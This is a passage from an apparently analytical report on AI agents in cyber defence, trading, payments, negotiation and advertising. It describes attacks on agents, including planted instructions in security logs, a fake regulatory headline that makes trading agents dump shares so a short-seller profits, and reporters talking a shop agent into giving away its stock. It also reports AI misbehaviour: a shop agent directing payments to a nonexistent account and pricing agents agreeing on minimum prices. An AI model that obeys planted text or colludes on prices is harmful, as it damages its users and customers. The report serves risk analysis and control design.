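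An agent defending against cyber attacks is as exposed to adversaries as an agent in any other setting. Intruders want it to fail, and they write some of the emails, files and log entries it checks for signs of intrusion. They could plant text instructing the agent to treat an alert as a routine test. They may also be able to deceive it without instructions, by making their activity look enough like a scheduled backup.

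If an AI agent wrongly isolates a server, people notice within minutes because the server stops working. But if it wrongly closes an alert about a real intrusion, everything keeps working and the intruder stays inside. Monitoring is therefore weakest for closing alerts, which is the step organisations automate most freely.

A sensible arrangement would let agents isolate laptops and individual accounts immediately, but reconnect them after an hour unless a person confirms the decision. Security teams could cap the number of machines an agent may isolate in that hour, and require it to get approval from someone who is on call at night before isolating a central server. That person would have to be able to respond within the hour, or an intruder could wait to be reconnected. Analysts could also reopen a random sample of the alerts the agent has closed every day, and add some staged attacks,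 to see how many it misses.

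## What happens when agents trade in financial markets?

Conventional trading algorithms follow fixed rules, such as buying a share wherever it is a cent cheaper, and the fastest react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A language-model agent reads prices, news and company filings, reasons about them in text and requests an order. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed TradingAgents, a popular design, at more than four minutes per decision. Such an agent can't compete on speed, but it can follow a strategy written in plain English and act on almost anything it reads.

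Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to *Agents of change*, a speech by Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden on 30 June 2026. Breeden relies on a review by an industry body, and a firm with a profitable trading agent has little reason to describe it. Private investors' agents are easier to observe because the brokers that offer them also advertise them.

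### Robinhood's agents

On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through MCP. In September it announced agents inside its own app, which need no technical skill to set up. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that about 29 million customers would get access.

Robinhood (2026) reports that by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The comparison site Finder cites newer figures from Robinhood of about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades.

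Roberts writes that agents are "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but one use of a tool may only look up a price or a balance. If every use were a trade, the average trade over two months at that rate would be worth less than a dollar. The agents' trading is also small compared with everyone else's. Robinhood (2026) reports that its customers traded $325 billion of shares in total in October.

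Robinhood's main safeguard is a separate account. The agent can trade only with the money in that account, which caps the loss from a mistake, at least if the account doesn't trade with borrowed money. But Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that a connected agent can see the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, so a manipulated agent could leak information about accounts it can't trade in.

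Customers of the built-in agents approve each trade by default, but they can turn approval off at any time. For outside agents, Finder reports that the approval setting is not yet available to everyone. Waiting for approval causes a problem in trading that it doesn't cause in most other work, because the price moves while the order waits. Someone who approves a purchase an hour late may pay more than the agent planned, or buy when the reason for buying no longer applies.

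Robinhood also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock. A Loop that trades while its owner sleeps is of little use if the owner has to approve its trades. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the pre-release terms for employees who tested the product, allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute. It also warned that switching the agent off does not cancel orders it has already submitted.

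Customers bear the losses even when an agent trades without their approval, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, discloses that the company does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares an agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend, but that the law on liability is still unclear. The comparison is weak for the built-in agents, because a friend doesn't usually place the order, while Robinhood supplies the tools that do.

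### Knight Capital and the Flash Crash

No public record yet shows a language-model agent causing a large market failure. Two accidents with conventional software, one at a single firm and one across a market, show what such a failure might look like.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms, was running new code that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders reactivated a function that the firm had stopped using years earlier. The function could not detect when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. As Wang and Saxena recount, customers had placed only 212 orders, but in 45 minutes Knight's system sent out over 4 million of its own to fill them. The firm lost more than $460 million.

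Knight's staff made the failure worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function there too. A repair agent in a cloud system can make the same mistake. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had to keep or resell everything else it had bought, and it survived the week only because investors put in $400 million.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 happened without faulty code. According to US regulators, a fund manager's program was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-market futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date), at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Share prices fell by about 9%, and nearly a trillion dollars in market value disappeared within minutes, though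 most of it returned within the hour. Prosecutors later also blamed a London trader's deceptive orders.

Each program did what its programmers intended, and the damage came from how the programs reacted to one another. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange stopped the fall in futures. Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the earlier level, but an investor who had sold at half price bore the loss, even though the market recovered.

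### What published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents to see whether they guard against such failures. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None requires an agent both to record the source of a piece of news and to find a second source before acting on it.

Seven of the designs have public code, but none of the seven releases has code outside the model that limits losses or the size of a holding. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and an automatic stop on losses, but the released code contains neither. ContestTrade runs model-written code directly on the user's computer. The prompt used to generate that code also includes news stories, so a planted headline could lead to an attacker's code running on that computer.

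The audit is weaker evidence about agents that trade with real money. The seven releases are research prototypes that output decisions but cannot place orders. A developer who connects one to a broker also gets the broker's checks, and commercial designs are mostly secret. The gaps still matter to anyone who builds on this code, and more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have starred, or bookmarked, TradingAgents alone.

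### The fake headline

Wang and Saxena then tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash manage a holding of 300 shares. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. Half the descriptions included an unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the holding was already losing money, and Gemini often bought shares after a fall.

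The researchers also replayed real hoaxes. In 2000 a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped $2.2 billion off its market value in 16 minutes. The hoaxer had bet that the share price would fall. All three models sold everything when shown a version of the release. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Luna almost always held its shares after this tweet, usually noting that the news needed confirmation.

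Gemini sold in 28% of cases when it read the original tweet, and most of its other replies named the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. With "Barack Obama" changed to "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Apparently it had recognised the old story but was no better at judging a new one. A test that uses famous hoaxes could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

These models had to answer from a short description. A cautious agent with web access might look for a second report first, but the test doesn't show how often. Luna's replies to the tweet suggest that some models at least recognise the need for one.

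### Four hundred agents in a simulated market

One agent that sells 300 shares harms only its owner. To see what many would do, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in a single stock with a true value of $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes one decision every four minutes, at its own point in the cycle. It buys or sells with the probabilities measured in the tests. Ordinary investors, whom the researchers call value traders, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Steady selling therefore has a roughly predictable effect:

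fall in price, in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%.

The fake headline reaches about 14 in 15 agents. With 200 DeepSeek agents, that puts about 56,000 shares up for sale over four minutes, or 233 a second. The price would drop by about $2.90 if the sales arrived evenly, but each agent sells its whole holding in one order, and several orders can arrive within seconds of each other. The simulation also assumes that each sale moves the price up to five times as much in a volatile market, because buyers withdraw. As a result, the price fell by at least 5%, the study's threshold for a flash crash, in 92% of runs. This happened in 2% of runs with 100 agents, and in every run with 300 or more, whichever model they used.

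With 400 agents, the owners were 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares. An attacker could profit without breaking into any accounts by selling borrowed shares before posting the headline, then buying them back at the lowest price.

Some crashes happened without an attacker. DeepSeek agents sell when a falling price puts them at a loss, so 400 of them deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. When they made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the same crash reached 35.9%. Luna agents did not deepen the crash because they ignore price changes.

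The simulation included Limit Up-Limit Down, the trading pause that US exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. For large stocks, it keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. After the fake headline, trading did not pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell with the price and the band moved down too. In the 2010-sized crash, trading did pause, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

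The researchers tried three other controls. An automatic freeze blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without any input from the model. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A corroboration rule makes agents ignore news until a second source confirms it. The table gives the average of the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | Fake headline | Large sale by someone else | 2010-sized crash |
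|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration works only against false news, and it is less reliable than it appears in the table because news outlets copy one another. When corroboration failed for half of the 400 agents, the false headline crashed the market in 88% of runs. The freeze worked against every shock but caused some false alarms. In an hour without a shock, it halted DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times.

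Many investors use a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. When the simulated agents had stop-losses at 3%, 400 of 450 shocks led the price to fall by more than half, because each round of sales triggered the next. A stop-loss can protect one investor but endanger them all when many use it, so a loss limit for agents should halt their trading but not sell their shares.

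### Why a real market may be less fragile

Several of Wang and Saxena's own results give less cause for alarm. Real agents don't share a four-minute cycle, and when each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of headline runs instead of all of them, although 600 still did in 97%. When each agent split its sale into four orders, as professional traders commonly do, 200 agents never crashed the market, but 400 always did.

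The simulated stock is also thinly traded. Selling about $12 million of it in ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. The number of agents needed for a crash grew in proportion to the market's depth, reaching about 1,500 in a market five times as deep. Wang and Saxena point out that this is only 1% of the accounts Robinhood reported in September. But all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and follow one model's decisions, and Robinhood's customers can choose among thousands of stocks.

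The agents' holdings also look too large. Each simulated agent has $30,000 in one company, while Robinhood's $1.6 billion in trades across 200,000 accounts averages $8,000 per account, counting every purchase and sale since the launch. If each agent held $8,000, selling the same amount would take nearly four times as many agents.

In these results, a crash is harder to cause, but the same mechanism can still produce one. The simulation cannot show how likely a crash is in a real market, because its buyers follow one fixed rule and the shares' true value never changes. Real traders might rush to buy cheap shares or stop trading. Some results also depend on small samples of the models' answers. When the researchers resampled those answers at random, the percentage of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the large sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%.

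The result for the headline is more robust. In a separate check, Luna made the agents' decisions live for the ten minutes after the headline, and 200 agents again crashed the market in nine of ten runs.

Some features of Robinhood's product would make agents more alike. The company is offering one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of the year, so many customers will probably choose it. It also offers agents paid access to shared data services, including one that tracks talk about stocks on social media, where anyone can post a rumour. Weekend trading, which Robinhood hopes to start in early 2027, could add hours with fewer buyers than usual.

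### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

Regulators require conventional algorithms to have some of the protections that the academic designs lack. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to have systems that check each order before it reaches the exchange and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that looks like an error.

Suppose an agent misreads an instruction to buy $200 of Ford shares as $200,000. The account holds only $5,000, so the broker's software rejects the order regardless of the model's reasoning. If the agent misreads the amount as $2,000, the order will probably go through. Pre-trade limits cap the size of a mistake but don't check whether a permitted trade is sensible.

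The European Union's equivalent regulation, RTS 6, requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to limit the price, value and number of their orders, and to have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of their unfilled orders at once. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, so its value depends on how soon someone uses it; Knight Capital lost about $10 million for each minute of delay.

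The Knight case also shows that having a rule does not guarantee that a firm's controls will work. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force in 2012, but the SEC found that Knight's controls had failed to stop the erroneous orders. Knight became the first company the SEC penalised under the rule.

Wang and Saxena conclude that the 15 designs fall below the standard for conventional algorithms. That is a fair criticism of the designs, but the American rule places the duty on the broker, not on whoever wrote the strategy. A compliant broker applies the same checks to an agent's orders as to orders a person enters by hand.

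### Do the existing rules suffice?

Financial rules may not need to change for agents, because they mostly apply to orders, firms and conduct, whatever technology is used. Market manipulation is illegal whether a person or an agent does it, brokers must block excessive orders, and exchanges can pause trading. Agents also account for a tiny share of trading today. New rules written around current models might soon be out of date and could discourage firms from using agents that reduce errors.

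Breeden doubts that this will be enough. Breeden says the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic. If agents respond in similar ways to the same triggers, they could amplify a fall in prices. Breeden therefore asks, without proposing a rule, whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to learn which features of agents cause herding.

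American authorities have also identified the risk but have not settled on a response. The brokerage regulator FINRA warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval or exceed what the user intended, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. It recommends that brokers add safeguards, track what agents do and work out where people need to oversee them. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about agentic trading, including how the SEC deals with herding, and asked for answers by 31 July.

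The existing rules look adequate for a failure like Knight's if firms follow them, but they are weaker against a crowd of small investors. In the simulation, each agent sells 300 shares that its owner holds, so every order would pass a pre-trade check, and the exchange's pause reacts too late or not at all. A broker that hosts many agents could fill this gap because it can see their combined orders in each stock. It could freeze those orders after a sharp fall without knowing anything about the models, though no rule described here clearly requires it to.

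### How exposed are investors and markets?

An order for a widely traded share usually completes in less than a second, so a customer who needs a minute to check it can't finish in time. An agent may spend four minutes on a decision, which would leave plenty of time for a check, but only if someone is waiting to make it.

Completed trades are hard to reverse. A mistaken purchase can be resold, but it isn't quite compensable in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, because nobody knows in advance what the resale will cost, and sometimes the mistake makes money. Exchanges cancel trades only at extreme prices, and in both 2010 and 2012 the cancellations covered a small part of the losses.

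Adversaries are a greater problem in financial markets than in software maintenance or a closed control room. Other traders profit when an agent sells too cheaply, and they can influence the agent without access to its account, through news, social media or the market price. Planted news is harder to filter out than prompt injection because it contains a false claim about a company rather than an instruction.

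A private investor can usually lose only the money in the agent's account. A professional firm can lose far more, as Knight did, and a crash can harm people who have never used an agent. Today, a large loss would still most plausibly fall on a single firm, because retail agents trade too little to move most stocks. The most likely exception is a small, thinly traded company whose stock becomes popular with agents.

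Owners can quickly learn that a trading agent has lost money, but trading records give them little help in working out why. Robinhood notifies customers of every trade, and prices are public. However, the notification arrives after the trade, and a loss caused by a planted rumour looks much like ordinary bad luck. An owner who sees three losing trades in a week can't easily tell whether the agent is unlucky, unskilled or under attack.

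## What happens when agents pay, buy and negotiate?

An investor can compare an agent's trade with the public price of the share. Most other things that agents buy have no single market price, so the buyer may never learn that the agent paid too much. But shops often accept returns, while stock exchanges rarely reverse trades. A buyer's protection depends largely on how the agent pays.

### One purchase, step by step

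Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy a coffee machine for under $300 with a company card.

1. The manager sets a spending cap, preferably as a hard limit on the card and not just a figure in the prompt.
2. The agent compares machines and picks one for $280. The company can require the manager's approval at this point.
3. The agent submits the card details. The bank that issued the card runs a fraud check and accepts or declines the payment within seconds.
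4. The shop packs the order. The manager can usually cancel until it ships.
5. The card network settles the payment, moving the money to the shop's bank within a few days.
6. If the machine is unsuitable, the manager can ask the shop for a refund. If it never arrives, the manager can ask the bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop. Buyers often have about 120 days to do this.

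A purchase can pass all these checks and still be a mistake. The machine might take capsules that the office can't get, for example. The payment wouldn't be fraudulent and the machine would match its description, so the manager would depend on the shop's returns policy. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* adds that chargeback rules assume one clear order placed at human speed. It isn't obvious whether the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant should answer for a purchase that a malicious prompt caused.

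A cryptocurrency transfer has fewer points at which anyone can stop it. The most widely used system for agents is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. When an agent requests something from a server, such as a weather forecast, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. An intermediary verifies the payment and records it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Nearly all payments use USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. On Base, the main blockchain for x402, settlement takes less than a second, according to Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026). Other blockchains can take minutes. Once a payment settles, the buyer gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

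| Way to stop or reverse it | Card | x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Limit on the card | Limit on the wallet |
| Approval | Practical for most purchases | Can cost more than the purchase |
| Fraud check | The bank can decline | No bank checks the payment |
| Refund | Depends on the shop and local law | Depends on the seller's goodwill |
| Chargeback | For fraud, non-delivery and some disputes | None |

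CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* puts the cost of each manual approval at 3 to 10 cents, assuming the person's time is worth $25 an hour. At that rate, approving a one-cent purchase costs more than the purchase itself. Google's payment protocol AP2 therefore has the user sign a "mandate" in advance that defines what the agent may do and within what limits.

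An agent's wallet needs a cap on total spending as well as a limit on each payment, or it should hold only as much as its owner can afford to lose. An agent stuck in a loop that buys the same five-cent item ten times a second spends $1,800 in an hour, even though each payment is small. Stein cites cases of much larger losses, in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

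### How much do agents spend?

Anyone can count x402 payments on the public ledgers, but the ledgers don't show whether an agent or an ordinary script made them. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracking company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found about $52.7 million in payments between May 2025 and September 2026. Hodge then removed payments people made to themselves, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sales by sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that seemed to come from agents.

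Hodge estimates that agents spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the low end of the range. The high end would average about $120,000 a month. Hodge's stricter test also counts as a script any address that keeps paying the same price, so it misses agents that use only one service. The total is tiny on any of these estimates.

The individual payments are tiny too. Cryptopolitan (2026) reports 8.7 million transfers worth $367,950 in the week of 17 August, an average of about four cents. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), citing the analysis company Chainalysis, reports that the largest category is payment for using AI models. These figures leave out card payments, which agents would normally use to book a flight or order a coffee machine.

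### Agents that buy for a business

Companies automated bargaining with suppliers before today's agents existed. In 2021 Walmart's Canadian business tested a chatbot from Pactum on 89 suppliers of goods and services for its own use, such as shopping carts. Walmart's buyers decided in advance which terms the chatbot could trade, including price and the time allowed for payment. It reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, in 11 days on average, and saved 1.5%. The buyers had no time to bargain with most of these suppliers, so even a mediocre deal was an improvement.

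In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs gave an agent much more freedom, though much less money. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, choosing the stock, setting prices and answering customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Staff talked it into discounts and free goods. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

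Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company installed newer models and better tools. It also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check each purchase.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with the power to approve financial decisions. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots. When an engineer proposed fixing a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered months later, neither agent objected, and a staff member had to point out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

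Customers who wanted the agent to fail could still make it fail. Wall Street Journal reporters tested both versions and manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs then opened a real shop in San Francisco under an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude and is unrelated to OpenAI's models of that name. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and manages two human employees. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that it repeatedly ordered too many candles and told callers it had ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell. By September the shop was losing money fast and had no customers, according to an account of a visit relayed by Slashdot. The repeated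 candle orders are better evidence of a weakness in the agent than the losses are, because many new shops fail under human managers and the founders cared more about finding the agent's weaknesses than making a profit.

Elsewhere, businesses can keep a person in charge of the final step. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that AI suppliers offer ready-made designs in which a merchant's agent prepares a price change or promotion and an operator approves it.

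### Who gets the better deal?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when agents traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The volunteers told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One volunteer ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

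At the same time, Anthropic ran three other versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each volunteer had a 50% chance of getting a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

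People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred Haiku's results. These were colleagues trading cheap goods, with no strong reason to exploit one another. A company whose supplier has the better agent may be just as unaware, with far more at stake.

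The evidence that stronger models negotiate better is mixed. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) cites research by Zhu and colleagues in which people relying on less capable models did systematically worse. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining performance, except within Google's Gemini series. Size is only a rough guide to capability, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A buyer would do better to test a model on the kind of bargaining it will do.

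Such a test has to measure how good the deals are as well as whether the agent reaches them, because agents nearly always do. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which models run an online business for a year, only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. The quality of the deals varied much more. Accepting a supplier's first quote earned a score of 0.50, and the models scored between 0.60 and 0.81. No model got a supplier down to its lowest acceptable price.

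Delay can also waste much of a deal's value. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents negotiating simulated supply contracts reached agreement 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the possible value. But they took about three rounds of offers, while ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25 on average. With losses from delay subtracted, the agents kept 66.2% of the value, compared with 96.4% for ideal bargainers.

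Agents also sometimes overspend. Zhu and colleagues found that some ignored the budget their user had set. A limit on the card would prevent the overspending.

### How a seller can exploit an agent fairly

A seller can profit from an agent's weaknesses without lying to it or planting instructions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use this to bargain. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, so a supplier that expects to deal with such an agent can start with a high price to get a better deal.

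Sellers can also win business from AI agents by replying quickly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents deal with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent might look for a Mexican restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches for candidates, asks them questions, receives offers and pays. When the search results were ideal, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models also favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as great an advantage as offering better quality.

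Those models are now old, but *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that sell, which fixate on the bids they already have instead of looking for other buyers. Several businesses may also exploit an agent together without agreeing to. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and their sellers independently learned strategies that took advantage of shopping agents' biases.

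A bad contract can go unnoticed for months because nothing appears to be wrong. Suppose an agent agrees to pay $47 a box for paper that a careful buyer could get for $42, and the company uses 1,000 boxes a month. The paper arrives on time, and the accounts department confirms that every invoice matches the contract. Because nobody compares the contract price with what other suppliers charge, the company loses $5,000 a month and may not find out until it asks for other quotes at renewal.

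A company could catch this sooner by having a person get rival quotes for a random sample of the agent's deals before signing them. The same sample would show whether some suppliers consistently get better terms from the agent than from human buyers.

### High prices without an agreement

Agents can also set prices for sellers, and if those prices are too high, the harm may fall on customers who don't use agents. Economists study pricing in a simple market where several sellers offer the same product and customers buy the cheapest. Suppose the product costs two sellers $10 per unit, both charge $15, and 100 customers buy one unit each, split evenly between them. Each seller makes a $250 profit. If one cuts its price to $14.90, it wins all the customers and makes $490, until the other undercuts it. Repeated undercutting pushes the price down towards $10. Both sellers would earn more by staying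 at $15, but each has to resist the immediate gain from a cut.

Language models can keep prices high without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits Fish and colleagues with the first experiments on this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a later test in which three to eight agents competed to sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

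How a business sets up its agent makes a large difference. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements:

- In the first, the model set a new price every period after seeing the full price history, including its rival's prices. Two such agents kept prices well above cost.
- In the second, the model saw a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose how often to charge each possible price. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

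In a third pattern, seen in some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other regularly undercut it to win customers, but both prices could stay above cost. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices. Most of the conventional pricing algorithms the researchers tested moved towards the competitive price, so replacing them with language models could leave customers worse off.

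High prices are harder to maintain when sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that an agent that gives less weight to future profits has more reason to undercut now. Real markets also have more sellers than most experiments, and their products aren't identical. Still, pricing software has raised prices outside the laboratory. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that faced a single local competitor. Profit margins rose after both the station and its competitor adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software wasn't a language model, and the study doesn't show how often language models would do the same.

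Having a manager approve each price wouldn't solve the problem. The manager has no reason to refuse a proposed price of $15 when a rival also charges $15, and the firm profits from it. Competition law generally prohibits agreements between sellers, and these sellers may not have made one.

### One agent each, or one for everybody?

Agents can also fail their users when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. In all 77 scenarios, users shared a limited resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group order or booking.

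The group orders are closest to ordinary shopping. In each, 4 to 16 people share a food order with a spending cap or split the cost of a place to stay. One person has a particular request, such as paying more so that the others pay less, or eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as a team of agents that could message one another.

Poor timing appears to explain much of the difference. In 94 to 99% of the completed team orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent's prompt before payment in only 47 to 67% of cases. In 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, the agents also undid one another's choices at least once, for instance by removing a dish that someone had asked for.

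The researchers then reran the failed orders with different safeguards. The table gives the share of reruns that honoured the request.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can pay | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can pay until they have read all messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The best remedy varied with the task. Putting one agent in charge of payment made almost no difference, but a hard limit on paying too early helped a lot. When agents shared a computing budget, teams running Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Adding a lead agent helped in that task. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

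A coordinator is often not an option because a buyer and a supplier won't usually trust the same agent to represent them both. Reid and colleagues warn of failures between organisations' agents that no single organisation's controls can address. The shop or booking site that hosts the shared order is better placed to act, since it can refuse payment until every agent is up to date.

### How much can a buyer lose?

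The review window depends on what the agent is doing. If an x402 payment settles in one second and a person needs ten seconds to check it, the ratio of time available to time needed is 0.1. For an online order that ships after twelve hours and takes a manager two minutes to check, the ratio is 360. A supply contract may allow days for review before signing, so letting an agent sign alone gives up a safeguard that would take little time.

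Reversibility varies just as much. Xu and colleagues give financial transactions an irreversibility weight of 0.90, which is too high for a card purchase with free returns and too low for a cryptocurrency payment to a thief. A company can end a bad contract early if it negotiated that right, but it usually can't recover what it has already overpaid.

Agents that pay, buy and negotiate have among the highest exposure to adversaries of any setting. A buying agent constantly deals with sellers, and most of them gain if it overpays. They also write the product pages, offers and messages it reads. Most sellers aren't criminals and want to keep their customers, which limits how much they will exploit the agent.

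A spending cap limits the loss from a single purchase, and the sums in trials so far have been small. Contracts are riskier, because an agent with no access to money can still commit a company to years of payments. High prices can harm the most people, since every customer in a market pays them.

Payments leave excellent records of how much money moved and when, but a blockchain address doesn't identify who is responsible for the agent behind it. The records are much less useful for judging whether a purchase was good. A buyer who pays $38 for a bicycle can see the price but not the offers a better agent would have obtained.

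## What happens when agents run advertising and persuasion?

In online advertising, the business that sells the space usually also runs the software that spends the buyer's money, whereas a company that buys supplies through an agent can choose one that doesn't belong to the supplier. Meta, for example, earns more when an advertiser spends more, although it also needs results good enough to keep the customer. A failure can waste the advertiser's money or spread a false claim, and a false belief is much harder to correct than lost money is to count and recover.

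### How an automated campaign works

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, describes Meta's main set of tools for automated campaigns. For a shop that sells running shoes, a campaign would work like this:

1. The owner chooses an objective, such as online sales, sets a budget of $100 a day, names a country, and uploads photographs and text.
2. The system combines these into many versions of the advertisement. With the right settings on, AI also writes new text and alters the images.
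3. When someone opens Instagram, one model narrows tens of millions of advertisements to thousands while the page loads, and another ranks them.
4. The system bids for the space in an automatic auction.
5. It records who buys, then moves money towards the versions and audiences that sell the most shoes.

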